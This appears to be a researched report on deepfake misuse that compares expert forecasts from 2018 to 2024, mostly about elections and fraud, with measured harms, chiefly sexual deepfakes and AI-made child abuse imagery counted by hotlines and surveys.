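# Deepfake misuse: what experts forecast, what was measured, and what it implies for frontier AI

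## What are deepfakes, and how can a forecast of their misuse be wrong?

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that a machine-learning model has produced or altered so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The word dates from late 2017. From 2018 on, academics, journalists and governments regularly warned about misuse of the technology, and most of their warnings concerned elections and fraud. Most of the misuse that hotlines, surveys and researchers have since counted has been sexual, consisting of faked nude or pornographic images of women and children. Whether the experts were wrong depends on what exactly they forecast and how one measures harm.

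Deepfakes are a kind of generative media, meaning any image, video or audio that a machine-learning model produces or alters. A generated landscape is generative media but not a deepfake. People make cheap fakes without AI, by mislabelling, cropping or slowing down real footage, so cheap fakes are not generative media.

### What the software does

Face-swapping software replaces one person's face in an existing picture or video with another's, keeping the pose, lighting and background. Its model is trained on many pictures of a face and learns to separate the person's identity from their expression, the angle and the light. It can then draw the new face with the old face's expression, frame after frame. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two related techniques. Reenactment keeps the target's own face but takes its expressions from a video of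 someone else, and lip-syncing redraws the mouth to fit new audio. In each case, a real picture or video supplies most of what the viewer sees.

Image generators don't need an existing recording. They create a picture from a written description. Many are diffusion models. Developers gradually add random noise to real pictures and train the model to remove it step by step. After training, the model can start from pure noise and produce a new picture. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) argue in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that this differs in kind from face-swapping. A face-swapper warps a particular image of a person, whereas a generator trained on enough labelled pictures of someone can place that person in almost any scene. The generator also takes far less skill to use. Other software alters a photograph that the user supplies. Its model doesn't need to have been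 trained on pictures of that person, so someone with no public profile is as exposed as a celebrity.

Voice cloning imitates a particular person's speech, either by reading typed text in their voice or by converting another person's speech into that voice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Video generators now make whole scenes from text, so a forger can invent an event as well as alter a recording of a real one.

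The boundary between ordinary editing and deepfakes is less clear. Colour correction is uncontroversial. A news photograph with a digitally thinned crowd is misleading, but it doesn't attribute false statements to anyone. Gazis and colleagues define deepfakes as media that create a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, with material help from AI.

The word "credible" ties that definition to deception, a problem most of the literature shares. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model, with manual checks, to sort 826 peer-reviewed papers. Of the 659 that defined the term, 94.7% included an intent to deceive. Yet sexual deepfakes often deceive nobody. In 404 Media's *Subtlefakes*, a reporter who saw one of the first in 2017 recalls that the problem was never that people thought the actress had made the film. Bengio and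 colleagues point out that AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) does harm even when every viewer knows it is synthetic. A researcher who defines deepfakes by deception may overlook abuse in which nobody is fooled.

Loose use of the word "deepfake" also makes counts unreliable. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) lists four meanings that journalists and researchers use: non-consensual images of people, any believable AI depiction of people or events, any use of AI to represent people, and everything that generative AI makes. As a result, trackers of AI misuse in democracies include consensual and harmless items as well as malicious ones. Two trackers can both report a rise in "deepfakes" while counting different things.

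### Where the word came from

According to the Stanford engineer Timothy Anderson, a Reddit forum opened on 2 November 2017 for pornographic videos in which AI had mapped the faces of well-known actresses onto existing clips. The name came from a user who called himself "deepfakes", a blend of deep learning (a branch of machine learning) and fake. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* (2018) describes how its reporters tracked him down that December and published the first in-depth article. By mid-January other users had packaged the method into software that needed little skill. Then they moved on from celebrities, and some shared videos of former girlfriends and other private people who didn't know their faces had been copied. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018.

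The first known misuse of deepfakes was sexual. Within about three months of the word's appearance, public sources had also documented easy-to-use software and victims who were not famous. Anyone who forecast deepfake misuse after that could have known about this case.

Attention was already moving away from pornography. An NPR (2018) piece on the pornographic videos also covered a research demonstration that altered the facial expressions of Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Samantha Cole, the reporter who had broken the Reddit story, told NPR that politicians were easy targets too, because so many images of them are public. Later in 2018, Cole wrote in VICE that the videos had become a symbol of truth's decline. The word "deepfake" came to cover every kind of AI impersonation.

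### The kinds of abuse

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sorts harmful deepfakes into three groups in *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024). Some demean people by showing them in false and humiliating situations, often sexual ones. Some defraud people by misrepresenting who someone is, as in fake adverts and romance scams. Others disinform people by spreading falsehoods about subjects such as elections, wars and health. The groups overlap, since an abuser can use a sexual deepfake to extort money or to drive a female journalist out of public life.

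Most of the first group is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual or nude imagery of a person, real or faked, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. If the person is a child, it is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Another harm doesn't require a fake. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine, damaging recording as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend.

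We can think of each of these as a misuse channel, a kind of harmful use defined by who does it, to whom and for what gain. A teenager who fakes a nude picture of a classmate and a gang that clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom may use related technology, but they have different motives, victims and obstacles. A forecast about "deepfakes" in general doesn't specify which channel will grow.

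Channels also differ in when the harm begins. Bariach and colleagues separate harms that arise when someone generates an image from harms that arise only when someone distributes it. A misleading picture of a politician does harm only once someone shares it, whereas generating CSAM is harmful in itself, and many people would say the same of a sexual image of an adult who never agreed to it. People monitoring public websites won't see harms of this second kind unless the image is posted there.

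### Which forecasts can anyone score?

Warnings about deepfakes take several forms. Few were predictions with a date attached, but people tend to judge them all as if they were.

The most common kind of forecast is the scenario, a story about something that could happen, such as a faked video of a candidate that spreads hours before the polls open. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes a long-standing divide between scenario planners, who hold that there are so many possible futures that one can speak only of plausibility, and forecasters, who believe they can calculate odds. A plausible story remains plausible even if the event never happens, so no outcome counts against it. For example, in Scientific American's *Deepfakes and the New AI-Generated Fake Media Creation-Detection Arms Race*, researchers who had built an early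 detection method say that deepfakes were still expensive compared with repurposed real footage and that fact-checkers could usually expose them. But they also advise readers to stay alert for a crafted video released just before voting. Both points are sensible, but together they fit a quiet election and a chaotic one equally well.

A whole set of scenarios can still fail, though, if the thing that happened appears in none of them.

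Probabilities and bets with deadlines are at the other end, like a wager that researchers made in 2018 about a political deepfake. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old long-range forecasts to grade and found that most could not be graded. Some were too vague, such as "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", from 1964, because nobody said how accurate "reliable" was. By contrast, "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000", from 1972, can be checked. Others were precise, but the data to check them did not exist. Hardly any came with a stated confidence, and without one, a forecaster who is right half the time could be well calibrated or badly overconfident. There was also usually no baseline, so one could not tell a hard forecast from an easy one. For example, "Someone will make a deepfake of a candidate in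 2024" would have come true, but it was too easy a forecast to show any skill.

Once all of that is in place, a forecast can be graded with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 2018 people had forecast whether a deepfake would decide a national election by a given date, and none did. A forecast of 90% would score 0.81, 50% would score 0.25, and 10% would score 0.01. A single question is little evidence of skill, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so it takes many such forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

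Expert panels often rank threats, but a ranking can be scored only if the panel named its criterion and somebody later measured harm in the same terms. A panel that ranks by expected harm multiplies the chance of an event by its size. It would rank a 1% yearly chance of a disaster worth 1,000 units of harm, which averages 10 units a year, above a certain harm of 8 units a year. In about 99 years out of 100 the disaster won't happen and the ranking will look wrong, even though it was correct by the panel's criterion. This is the standard defence of worrying about tail risks, which are unlikely events whose harm would be very large. The defence is fair, but it only works if the panel gave a number for the chance.

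### Three errors

"The experts were wrong about deepfakes" can mean three things.

A forecast may predict an event that does not occur. This can be shown only if the forecast had a deadline and someone looked for the event in the places where it would show. A warning can also help prevent the event it predicts. If election officials and newsrooms heed a forecast, prepare for a fake video and expose it within an hour, the forecast has helped avert a catastrophe, though it is hard to say how much.

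Forecasters may have failed to name a harm that did occur. Showing this requires reading everything they wrote, since a single sentence in an appendix could disprove it. The omission is a serious failure only if they could have known about the harm, as they plainly could have with sexual deepfakes after 2017.

Or forecasters may have named the harm but given it low priority. This error is the easiest to miss, because they can point to the paragraph where they mentioned the harm. Readers can detect it from how space, money and effort were allocated.

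*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) is the strongest recent statement of the case against the experts. It argues that researchers who build deepfake detectors prepared for face-swapped videos of public figures, while the harms that arrived were NCII made by the victims' peers, voice-clone scam calls and emotionally manipulative fraud. "Missed" here covers two of the three errors, false alarm and low priority. The false alarm concerned elections. Raza finds no documented case in the national elections of 2024 in which a deepfake video decisively changed the result, but grants that the nearest counterexamples are audio. The low priority shows in the research on detection. Of 389 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 that addressed a specific threat, 276 concerned video of public figures, 111 concerned synthetic voices, and one concerned peer-made NCII. This was not strictly an omission, since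 Raza traces the whole field back to the pornographic videos on Reddit.

However, paper counts are an imperfect guide to what people expected, because some of the imbalance reflects what detection is good for. A detector helps a voter or a bank clerk who needs to know whether a clip is fake, but it does much less for a woman who already knows that the picture of her is fake and wants it removed.

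### Four measures of harm

Even if the forecast is clear and the kind of error is settled, we still have to determine how much harm each channel did, and there are at least four ways to measure it.

The first kind of measure counts items, such as images, videos, recordings or reported incidents. Items are easy to count, and the numbers are often dramatic. The best-known is a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, which Bengio and colleagues were still repeating in the present tense in 2026. An item count depends heavily on its sampling frame, the set of places the counters looked. A count of deepfakes on public video sites will find mostly pornography and will miss voices cloned for phone calls, because nobody uploads those calls.

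Counting people harmed instead of videos avoids counting the same victim repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. That is roughly 350 people, enough to show that the abuse reaches far beyond celebrities. But such surveys miss victims who never found out, and they depend on people's willingness to answer. Exposure is also different from harm. Ofcom found that 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, but most of them presumably weren't harmed by it.

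Fraud looks much larger when deepfake misuse is measured by money lost than when it is measured by items or victims. Raza describes a 2024 case in which a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorised a transfer of $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. That counts as one incident and one victim, but in recorded losses it outweighs a great many faked nude pictures, whose costs (lost work, therapy, a change of school) are rarely recorded. Fraud is undercounted too, since victims are often too embarrassed to report it and police may record a voice-cloning scam under an older category.

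The last measure is damage to institutions such as elections, courts, and the press, and to the general habit of treating a recording as evidence. Gazis and colleagues regard this as the real deepfake problem. This damage has no natural unit, so liar's dividends can't be added up, and a fall in public trust has many causes besides AI.

Whether the forecasts were right depends on the measure. Raza compares research effort with incidents, victims and financial losses, and argues that better data would only strengthen the case, because the undercounted harms are images in encrypted chats and fraud hidden in other statistics. The argument is persuasive for those three measures, but the comparison omits a fourth, trust in genuine recordings, which many of the early warnings were about. Counts of images, victims or dollars cannot refute a 2018 forecast that fakes would wear away that trust. Testing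 it would take repeated surveys of trust, or a record of how often people in courts and campaigns successfully dismissed real evidence as fake.

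## What did experts predict from 2018 to 2024?

In February 2018, the month Reddit closed its deepfakes forum, 26 researchers published a long study of how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. Over the next six years, lawyers, police officers, politicians and AI researchers made their own forecasts. Nearly all of them predicted harm to elections or public debate, and many predicted fraud. Some also mentioned sexual abuse, but they rarely ranked it high, and a few mentioned it only as a sign of some other danger.

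### The first warnings

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, nine months before the word "deepfake" appeared. Experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism took part. The report considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It sorted the threats into digital security (hacking, for example), physical security (attacks with drones) and political security (surveillance and propaganda).

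Under political security, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a scenario with highly realistic videos of state leaders "seeming to make inflammatory comments they never actually made". It predicted that good, cheap forgeries would weaken video as proof and make it easier for people to deny true allegations, an effect later named the liar's dividend. Under digital security, it predicted that criminals would impersonate people with synthetic speech, and that chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". The 2024 fraud against Arup, which used synthetic colleagues on a video call, closely resembles that last scenario, though it happened about a year after the paper's five-year forecast window closed.

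They did mention sexual imagery in one passage at the end of the chapter on political security. They wrote that people had begun applying face-swapping to adult videos in late 2017, while the study was being written, and that the Reddit forums clearly labelled the videos as fictitious. They were concerned about the videos' realism, which they called "an early sign of the potential decline of 'seeing is believing'". They thought crackdowns by Reddit and other websites had probably slowed the technique's spread. They did not discuss how the videos affected the people shown in them.

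This is odd, because the general argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* fitted the case well. The paper argued that when AI makes an attack easier, more people can carry it out, they can do it more often, and it becomes worth attacking people who were not worth the effort before. Its example was spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient. By the same reasoning, people faking pornography would move from actresses to private women and girls, as users of the Reddit forum had already begun to do. Much of this abuse also fits the paper's definition of malicious use, which requires an intent to compromise someone's security, because many abusers intend harm, although a man who fakes a picture for himself may not.

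The word "deepfake" appeared after the paper's workshop, and the paper stated that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that people would invent uses nobody had foreseen. This partly excuses the paper. The caveat is reasonable, but it also means that nobody can score the scenarios for accuracy.

By the summer of 2018, Republican and Democratic politicians were predicting that deepfakes would be used in disinformation campaigns against the United States and other Western democracies, according to the Associated Press article *'Deepfake' videos latest move in high-tech election deception* (2018).

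### Chesney and Citron

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave sexual abuse much more attention in *Deep Fakes* (2019), which they had circulated as a draft in 2018. The article set out to survey everything people might do with the technology, good and bad. They reasoned from cases and analogies and gave no probabilities.

Chesney and Citron began with harm to individuals. Blackmailers could use deepfakes to demand money, business secrets or nude pictures, even from people with nothing to hide, because a victim might doubt that a denial would spread far enough. Fraudsters could support a false kidnapping claim with audio or video of the supposed hostage. On sexual exploitation, they quoted forum users who wanted to make, or had made, sexual videos of a former girlfriend and a former schoolmate, so they knew that the victims were not only celebrities. They predicted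 that "the majority of victims of fake sex videos will be female", since most victims of cyberstalking and non-consensual pornography already were. Those abuses were a good reference class, a set of past cases from which to take a starting estimate.

They also predicted that some people would make such videos to terrorise and humiliate, not just for sexual gratification. Victims could suffer at work too, they wrote, because employers search for applicants online and turn down those with embarrassing results.

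The article then turned to harms to society, most of them political. Chesney and Citron listed 11 scenarios, including fakes that show officials taking bribes or soldiers murdering civilians, reveal a candidate's "crimes" on the eve of a vote, set off riots with an Israeli official's remarks, or warn of a missile strike on Los Angeles. Separate passages covered public debate, elections, trust in institutions and social divisions. They argued that because voters make an irrevocable decision on a fixed day, a forger who releases a video shortly before an election leaves the victim no time to respond. They cited the French election of 2017, in which Russian operatives stole and altered documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign but released them too early and too clumsily to do much damage. A better-timed operation with a convincing video might have worked. They concluded that such interventions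 "are bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

That prediction is stated confidently but has no deadline, so several elections without major deepfake incidents can't refute it. The prediction about women is more modest, and anyone with a reasonable sample of victims can check it.

Chesney and Citron never ranked the harms, so they did not claim that political harm would outweigh sexual abuse, but their article's emphasis could give readers that impression. Its full title mentions privacy, democracy and national security, and in the introduction they predict that deepfakes will "migrate far beyond the pornography context". They were right, but the phrase makes pornography sound like only the starting point, when most of the countable abuse would stay there. Still, the article became one of the best-known works on the subject, and it is evidence against the claim that experts failed to foresee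 sexual deepfakes.

Citron took the argument to Congress on 13 June 2019, when the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies, held a hearing on the national security challenges of AI, manipulated media and deepfakes. Citron told the members about an Indian journalist whom abusers had targeted with a faked sex video, but the expertise on offer reflected the hearing's focus on national security. In *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Westling, of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, described a background in the psychology of trust and deception and in how information spreads online. Research on deception has little to offer victims when viewers already know the video is fake.

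### The workshop that ranked the threats

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Chesney and Citron ranked the dangers they listed. In February 2019, University College London and its Dawes Centre for Future Crime held a two-day workshop to catalogue and rank the crimes and acts of terrorism that AI might make possible over the next 15 years.

Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics in crime science, computer science and public policy, 10 came from defence, the police and government, and 7 came from companies. The public bodies included the Home Office, the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the College of Policing. The private organisations included iProov, which sells face-verification software, and the British Retail Consortium. The organisers named no victims' charity or abuse hotline among the participants, although the National Crime Agency investigates child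 sexual abuse.

The organisers prepared a set of possible crimes from academic papers, news stories and even fiction, and the delegates could add their own. Six small groups then rated the crimes separately on four dimensions:

- harm, to the victims or to society;
- criminal profit, meaning how far the crime achieves its aim, whether that is money, terror or a ruined reputation;
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime is with the technology and data available;
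- defeatability, scored so that a high number means the crime is hard to stop.

For each dimension a group placed sticky notes, one per crime, on a grid of seven columns running from least to most serious. The columns had room for 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes, so a group could put only one crime at each extreme. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups, and rescaled them so that every dimension had the same average and spread. Then they combined the four numbers:

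severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

Achievability plus defeatability represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and harm plus profit represents how bad it would be. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two sums, a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and bad. Suppose delegates gave a crime +2 for achievability and +2 for defeatability, but −2 for harm and 0 for profit. Its severity would be the smaller of 4 and −2, which is −2. The organisers warned that they had no firm basis for weighting the four dimensions and that the result was only broadly indicative.

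The workshop listed 20 crimes, though the organisers counted 18. Audio and video impersonation ranked first, with high scores on all four dimensions. The delegates considered three uses: posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, phoning to request access to secure systems, and faking videos of public figures to sway opinion. They doubted that detection software would work in the long run, and thought the only defence might be for people to stop trusting what they see, which would itself be harmful. The other crimes in the top group were using driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

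This result gives a single score to two kinds of deepfake misuse, fake family-emergency calls and impersonations of politicians. If the calls turn out to be common and the impersonations of politicians harmless, the first-place ranking will have been half right. The forecast runs to 2034, so it can't be fully judged yet.

The list did not include faked sexual images, and pornography came up only in asides. When discussing blackmail, the organisers mentioned an existing scam that needs no AI, in which criminals pretend to have compromising footage of the victim. When discussing ways to evade automated detection, they gave the example of hiding pornographic material from filters.

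The closest crime on the list was AI-assisted stalking, which also covered domestic abuse and coercive relationships. It was in the lowest group because the delegates gave it a low score for harm. The organisers explained that these crimes can be extremely damaging but cannot really be carried out at scale, because each one focuses on a single person.

This explanation assumes that a crime scales when one criminal reaches thousands of victims, as in phishing. A crime can also grow because thousands of people commit it, each against someone they know, as with faked nude pictures of classmates and colleagues. The total can then be very large even though each offence is small in scale. The workshop's method did not account for this, because delegates scored the harm of a crime assuming that somebody could commit it, and nobody estimated how many people would try.

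The organisers themselves wrote that delegates had typically rated severe harm to individuals below harm to large groups or to society, even when the wider harm was possibly smaller or poorly defined. They also thought current events, including anxiety about election interference, had clearly shaped the rankings, and that some of those concerns might prove short-lived or parochial.

In 2019 Thomas King, Nikita Aggarwal and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a literature review that sorted the crimes earlier writers had linked to AI. Sexual offences had their own category, alongside fraud and impersonation, but the discussion of them dealt mainly with sex robots because earlier writers had focused on those. A review of published predictions misses whatever those publications left out.

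### Bets and doubts about elections

Some researchers thought the election warnings were overblown. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal during the 2018* (2018) reports that people who study AI and its effects on society were betting cocktails on whether, by the end of that year, a deepfake of a political candidate would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Tim Hwang, who directed an initiative on AI ethics and governance at Harvard and MIT, said there seemed to be obvious financial reasons to use the technology, and asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

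Unlike most warnings of 2018, the wager specified an event, a threshold and a deadline. The "no" side appears to have won. Hwang wrote in December 2018 that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms. Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, ran a similar question limited to candidates for national office, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*. Its 81 forecasters jointly estimated a 20% chance, and the answer was no, giving a Brier score (squared error) of 0.04.

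Hwang argued in Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (2018) that propagandists had little reason to use deepfakes. They want to spread as much disinformation as possible with as few resources as possible, and deepfakes then required data, computing power and expertise but added little that a crude edit or a false caption could not do. He gave the example of a clip that the White House had shared to suggest that a CNN reporter had assaulted an intern, which had simply been sped up. He also argued that detection was improving, that fact-checkers could still find witnesses and check a claim however realistic the video was, and that publicity about deepfakes would put people on their guard. He bet that deepfakes would play no significant part in the 2020 elections.

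He expected the cost to fall eventually, but he thought that even cheap, undetectable deepfakes should not be the main concern, because the more important question is why people believe false stories. He thought this had little to do with the technology.

All of this is about public opinion. The essay mentions faked pornography once, in a list of impressive technical demonstrations. Yet Hwang concluded that deepfakes "may never pose a significant threat", without limiting the claim to politics. His essay was among the most careful election forecasts of the period, but its conclusion about deepfakes in general was wrong about the women whom users of the Reddit forum had already targeted. His reasons don't apply to them, because a false caption can easily replace a forged speech but not a sexual image of a particular person.

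Before the 2020 presidential election, forecasters disagreed more openly. John Villasenor, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in a video featured by Motionographer that deepfakes would be "a feature of the 2020 elections in some way". The phrase "in some way" makes this prediction hard to get wrong. The experts in CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* thought that a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote. They still feared the liar's dividend, the damage that the mere existence of deepfakes would do even if nobody released one.

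About a month before the vote, MPR News (2020) reported that few deepfakes had appeared because selective editing and outright lies were working well enough. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies visual misinformation, compared the deepfake to a bazooka and spliced video to a slingshot, and said, "And it turns out the slingshot works". Hwang had made the same argument in 2018, and the campaign so far supported it.

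Institutions concerned with propaganda nevertheless kept commissioning and publishing work on deepfakes. In May 2020 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, published *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a primer and forecast. Hwang, the best-known doubter, was writing for readers who worked on influence campaigns.

### Forecasts made after image generators arrived

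Text-to-image software reached the general public in 2022, and new forecasts followed, some of them numerical. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such an attempt would make the front page of a major news source, and 211 forecasters put the probability at 75%. The answer was yes, which gave the forecast a Brier score of 0.06. The question didn't specify the kind of damage, so a scam, a forged speech or a faked nude could all have settled it, and the result doesn't show which of these the forecasters expected.

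Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked a much narrower question, whether any politician in a G20 country would, before 2025, blame a deepfake for losing a major election. The final estimate from 187 forecasters was 1%, and no politician did so. But that was the estimate when the question closed, with no time left for the event to happen. Metaculus also scores the crowd's forecasts over a question's whole life, on a scale where always answering 50% earns zero. The crowd scored −51.7, so for much of the 19 months the question was open, it must have thought such a claim more likely than not, a false alarm that isn't visible in the final estimate.

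For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, about 1,500 experts rated the severity of 34 risks. They ranked misinformation and disinformation first over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The report linked this risk to generative AI and to the many national elections due in the next two years. It mentioned non-consensual deepfake pornography as an example of the new kinds of crime that would spread, but did not include it among the 34 risks.

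For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The scenario in which AI makes it easy to spread false information, with deepfakes as the example, ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came second, at 79%. None of the scenarios was about sexual abuse, so the survey can't show that AI researchers thought it less important than disinformation.

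The expert rankings of dangers made in these years, by the London workshop, the World Economic Forum, and Grace and colleagues, all left out faked sexual images. Chesney and Citron described the abuse at length but did not rank anything, so none of these forecasters compared sexual deepfakes with election fakes and fraud on a common scale.

| Forecast | Elections and public debate | Fraud | Sexual abuse |
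|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | Named in a scenario; not ranked | Named, as impersonation with synthetic speech; not ranked | Mentioned once, as a sign of falling trust in video |
| Researchers' wager, June 2018 | The only subject; no odds given | Not named | Not named |
| Metaculus question on the 2018 midterms | 20% chance of a widely seen candidate deepfake | Outside the question | Outside the question |
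| Chesney and Citron, 2018 draft, 2019 article | Named at length and called inevitable in time; not ranked | Named, as extortion and false kidnapping claims; not ranked | Named early, with mostly female victims expected; not ranked |
| Hwang in Undark, December 2018 | Named and doubted | Not named | Mentioned once, as a technical demonstration |
| University College London workshop, February 2019 | Part of the top-ranked crime | Part of the top-ranked crime; tailored phishing also in the top group | Not on the list; AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group |
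| King and colleagues, 2019 | Not a category | A category; not ranked | A category, mainly about sex robots; not ranked |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | Misinformation ranked first of 34 risks over two years | Market manipulation named as an example | Named as an example; not among the ranked risks |
| Grace and colleagues, January 2024 | False information ranked first of 11 concerns | Not asked about | Not asked about |

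## How much AI-made sexual abuse imagery has been measured?

In February 2019 the London workshop left faked sexual images off its list of crimes. That September, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection, counted deepfake videos on the internet and found that almost all were pornographic. Hotlines, survey researchers and campaigners have since made their own counts, but they looked in different places and counted different things (videos, still images, reports, people). Their totals can't meaningfully be added, and even comparing them is risky.

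### The census of 2019

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from the 7,964 Deeptrace had found in December 2018. It classed 96% of the 14,678 as pornography. The count excluded still images and audio.

Most of the pornography, 13,254 videos, was on websites devoted to deepfake pornography, which the researchers found through web searches and forum links. They found another 802 videos by searching the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites. Their search for non-pornographic deepfakes, which found 622 videos, was less thorough. Searching YouTube for "deepfake" brought up many videos that merely discussed the subject, so they counted only videos from channels that published little else. They would have missed a single faked speech posted by an ordinary user. They did not search Facebook or WhatsApp,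 and all their sources came from the English-speaking internet.

The 96% is therefore probably too high, but correcting it would not change the ranking. If the researchers found only one in ten of the non-pornographic videos, there were 6,220 of them, and pornography still made up 69% of the total.

The claim that deepfake pornography shows only women also comes from this census. Ajder and colleagues identified people in videos on the five largest dedicated sites by extracting names from the titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people. Everyone they identified was a woman, and 99% of them worked in entertainment. South Korean pop singers made up a quarter of all the people targeted. In the YouTube deepfakes, by contrast, 61% of the people were men.

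But this method could only recognise people who were already famous. A private woman rarely has a Wikidata entry, so the analysis would have left her out even if her name was in the title. Users of the Reddit forum were faking videos of former girlfriends by early 2018. The census didn't measure how common that was, and its 99% figure doesn't show that only celebrities were at risk.

The number of videos is also a poor measure of the number of victims, because each of the ten women who appeared most often was in more than 100 videos.

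The census also did not cover pictures that people made for themselves. In June 2019 a developer released an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It had 95,464 active users that month, according to the developer's figures, which Ajder and colleagues took from an advertisement offering the business for sale. If each user had made just one picture, the pictures would have outnumbered the videos in the census by more than six to one.

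The *International AI Safety Report* presented the 96% figure from 2019 as current in 2026, and nobody seems to have counted how often other writers do the same. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) uses a newer figure, 98%, which the technology blog Security Hero published in 2023. That figure is three years old and, like the 2019 one, describes videos. Since 2019, developers have released text-to-image software, apps that make fake nudes, and models that generate video from a sentence. Neither figure shows what share of deepfakes is pornographic in 2026.

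### What the British hotline found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it taken down, began monitoring AI-made material in early 2023. Its analysts assess pages reported by the public and also search the open web and the dark web themselves. The IWF counts each image or video that an analyst judges to be illegal and realistic enough to pass for a photograph. It counts cartoons and obviously computer-generated pictures separately because British law treats them differently.

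| Realistic AI-made CSAM assessed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not part of the half-year figure |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | no combined figure |

News stories quote both "8,029" and "about 4,500" as totals for 2025, but only the larger number includes videos. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 images for the year, and adding the 3,443 videos makes 8,029. In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that its analysts had found more AI images in six months than in all of 2025. The comparison figure for 2025 was then 4,512, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The difference of 74 between 4,512 and 4,586 may reflect a later revision. The IWF changed its video count from 3,440 in *AI becoming ‘child sexual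 abuse machine’* (2026), published in January, to 3,443 later in the year.

The table's 2024 figures are calculated from a two-year total. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the 8,029 from 2025 leaves about 7,000 for 2024, all but 13 of them still images.

The number of AI images fell by about a third in 2025. The total of images and videos rose by 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), but only because of the videos. The IWF has put the increase in videos at more than 26,000%, a percentage that is so large mainly because analysts had found only 13 the year before. From January to June 2026, analysts found 6,310 images, more than in all of 2025 but fewer than in all of 2024. They were finding images nearly three times as fast as in 2025, and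 if they kept up that pace, the 2026 total would be well above those of both earlier years.

In 2025, developers released several open-weight video models, which anyone can download and run. The IWF suggests that this may have led people making this material to switch from images to videos, which could explain why images fell while videos rose. Its analysts say they have seen people switch, but the charity does not record how often this happens. The IWF also cautions that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports.

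Analysts also recorded more reports containing realistic AI-made CSAM, up from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, while the average number of images or videos per report fell from 36 to 16. One large collection can hold more images than dozens of ordinary pages, so finding or missing a few large collections can change the annual total a lot. The 154% rise in reports is therefore probably better evidence that the material is spreading than the 14% rise in items, although more searching would also increase the number of reports.

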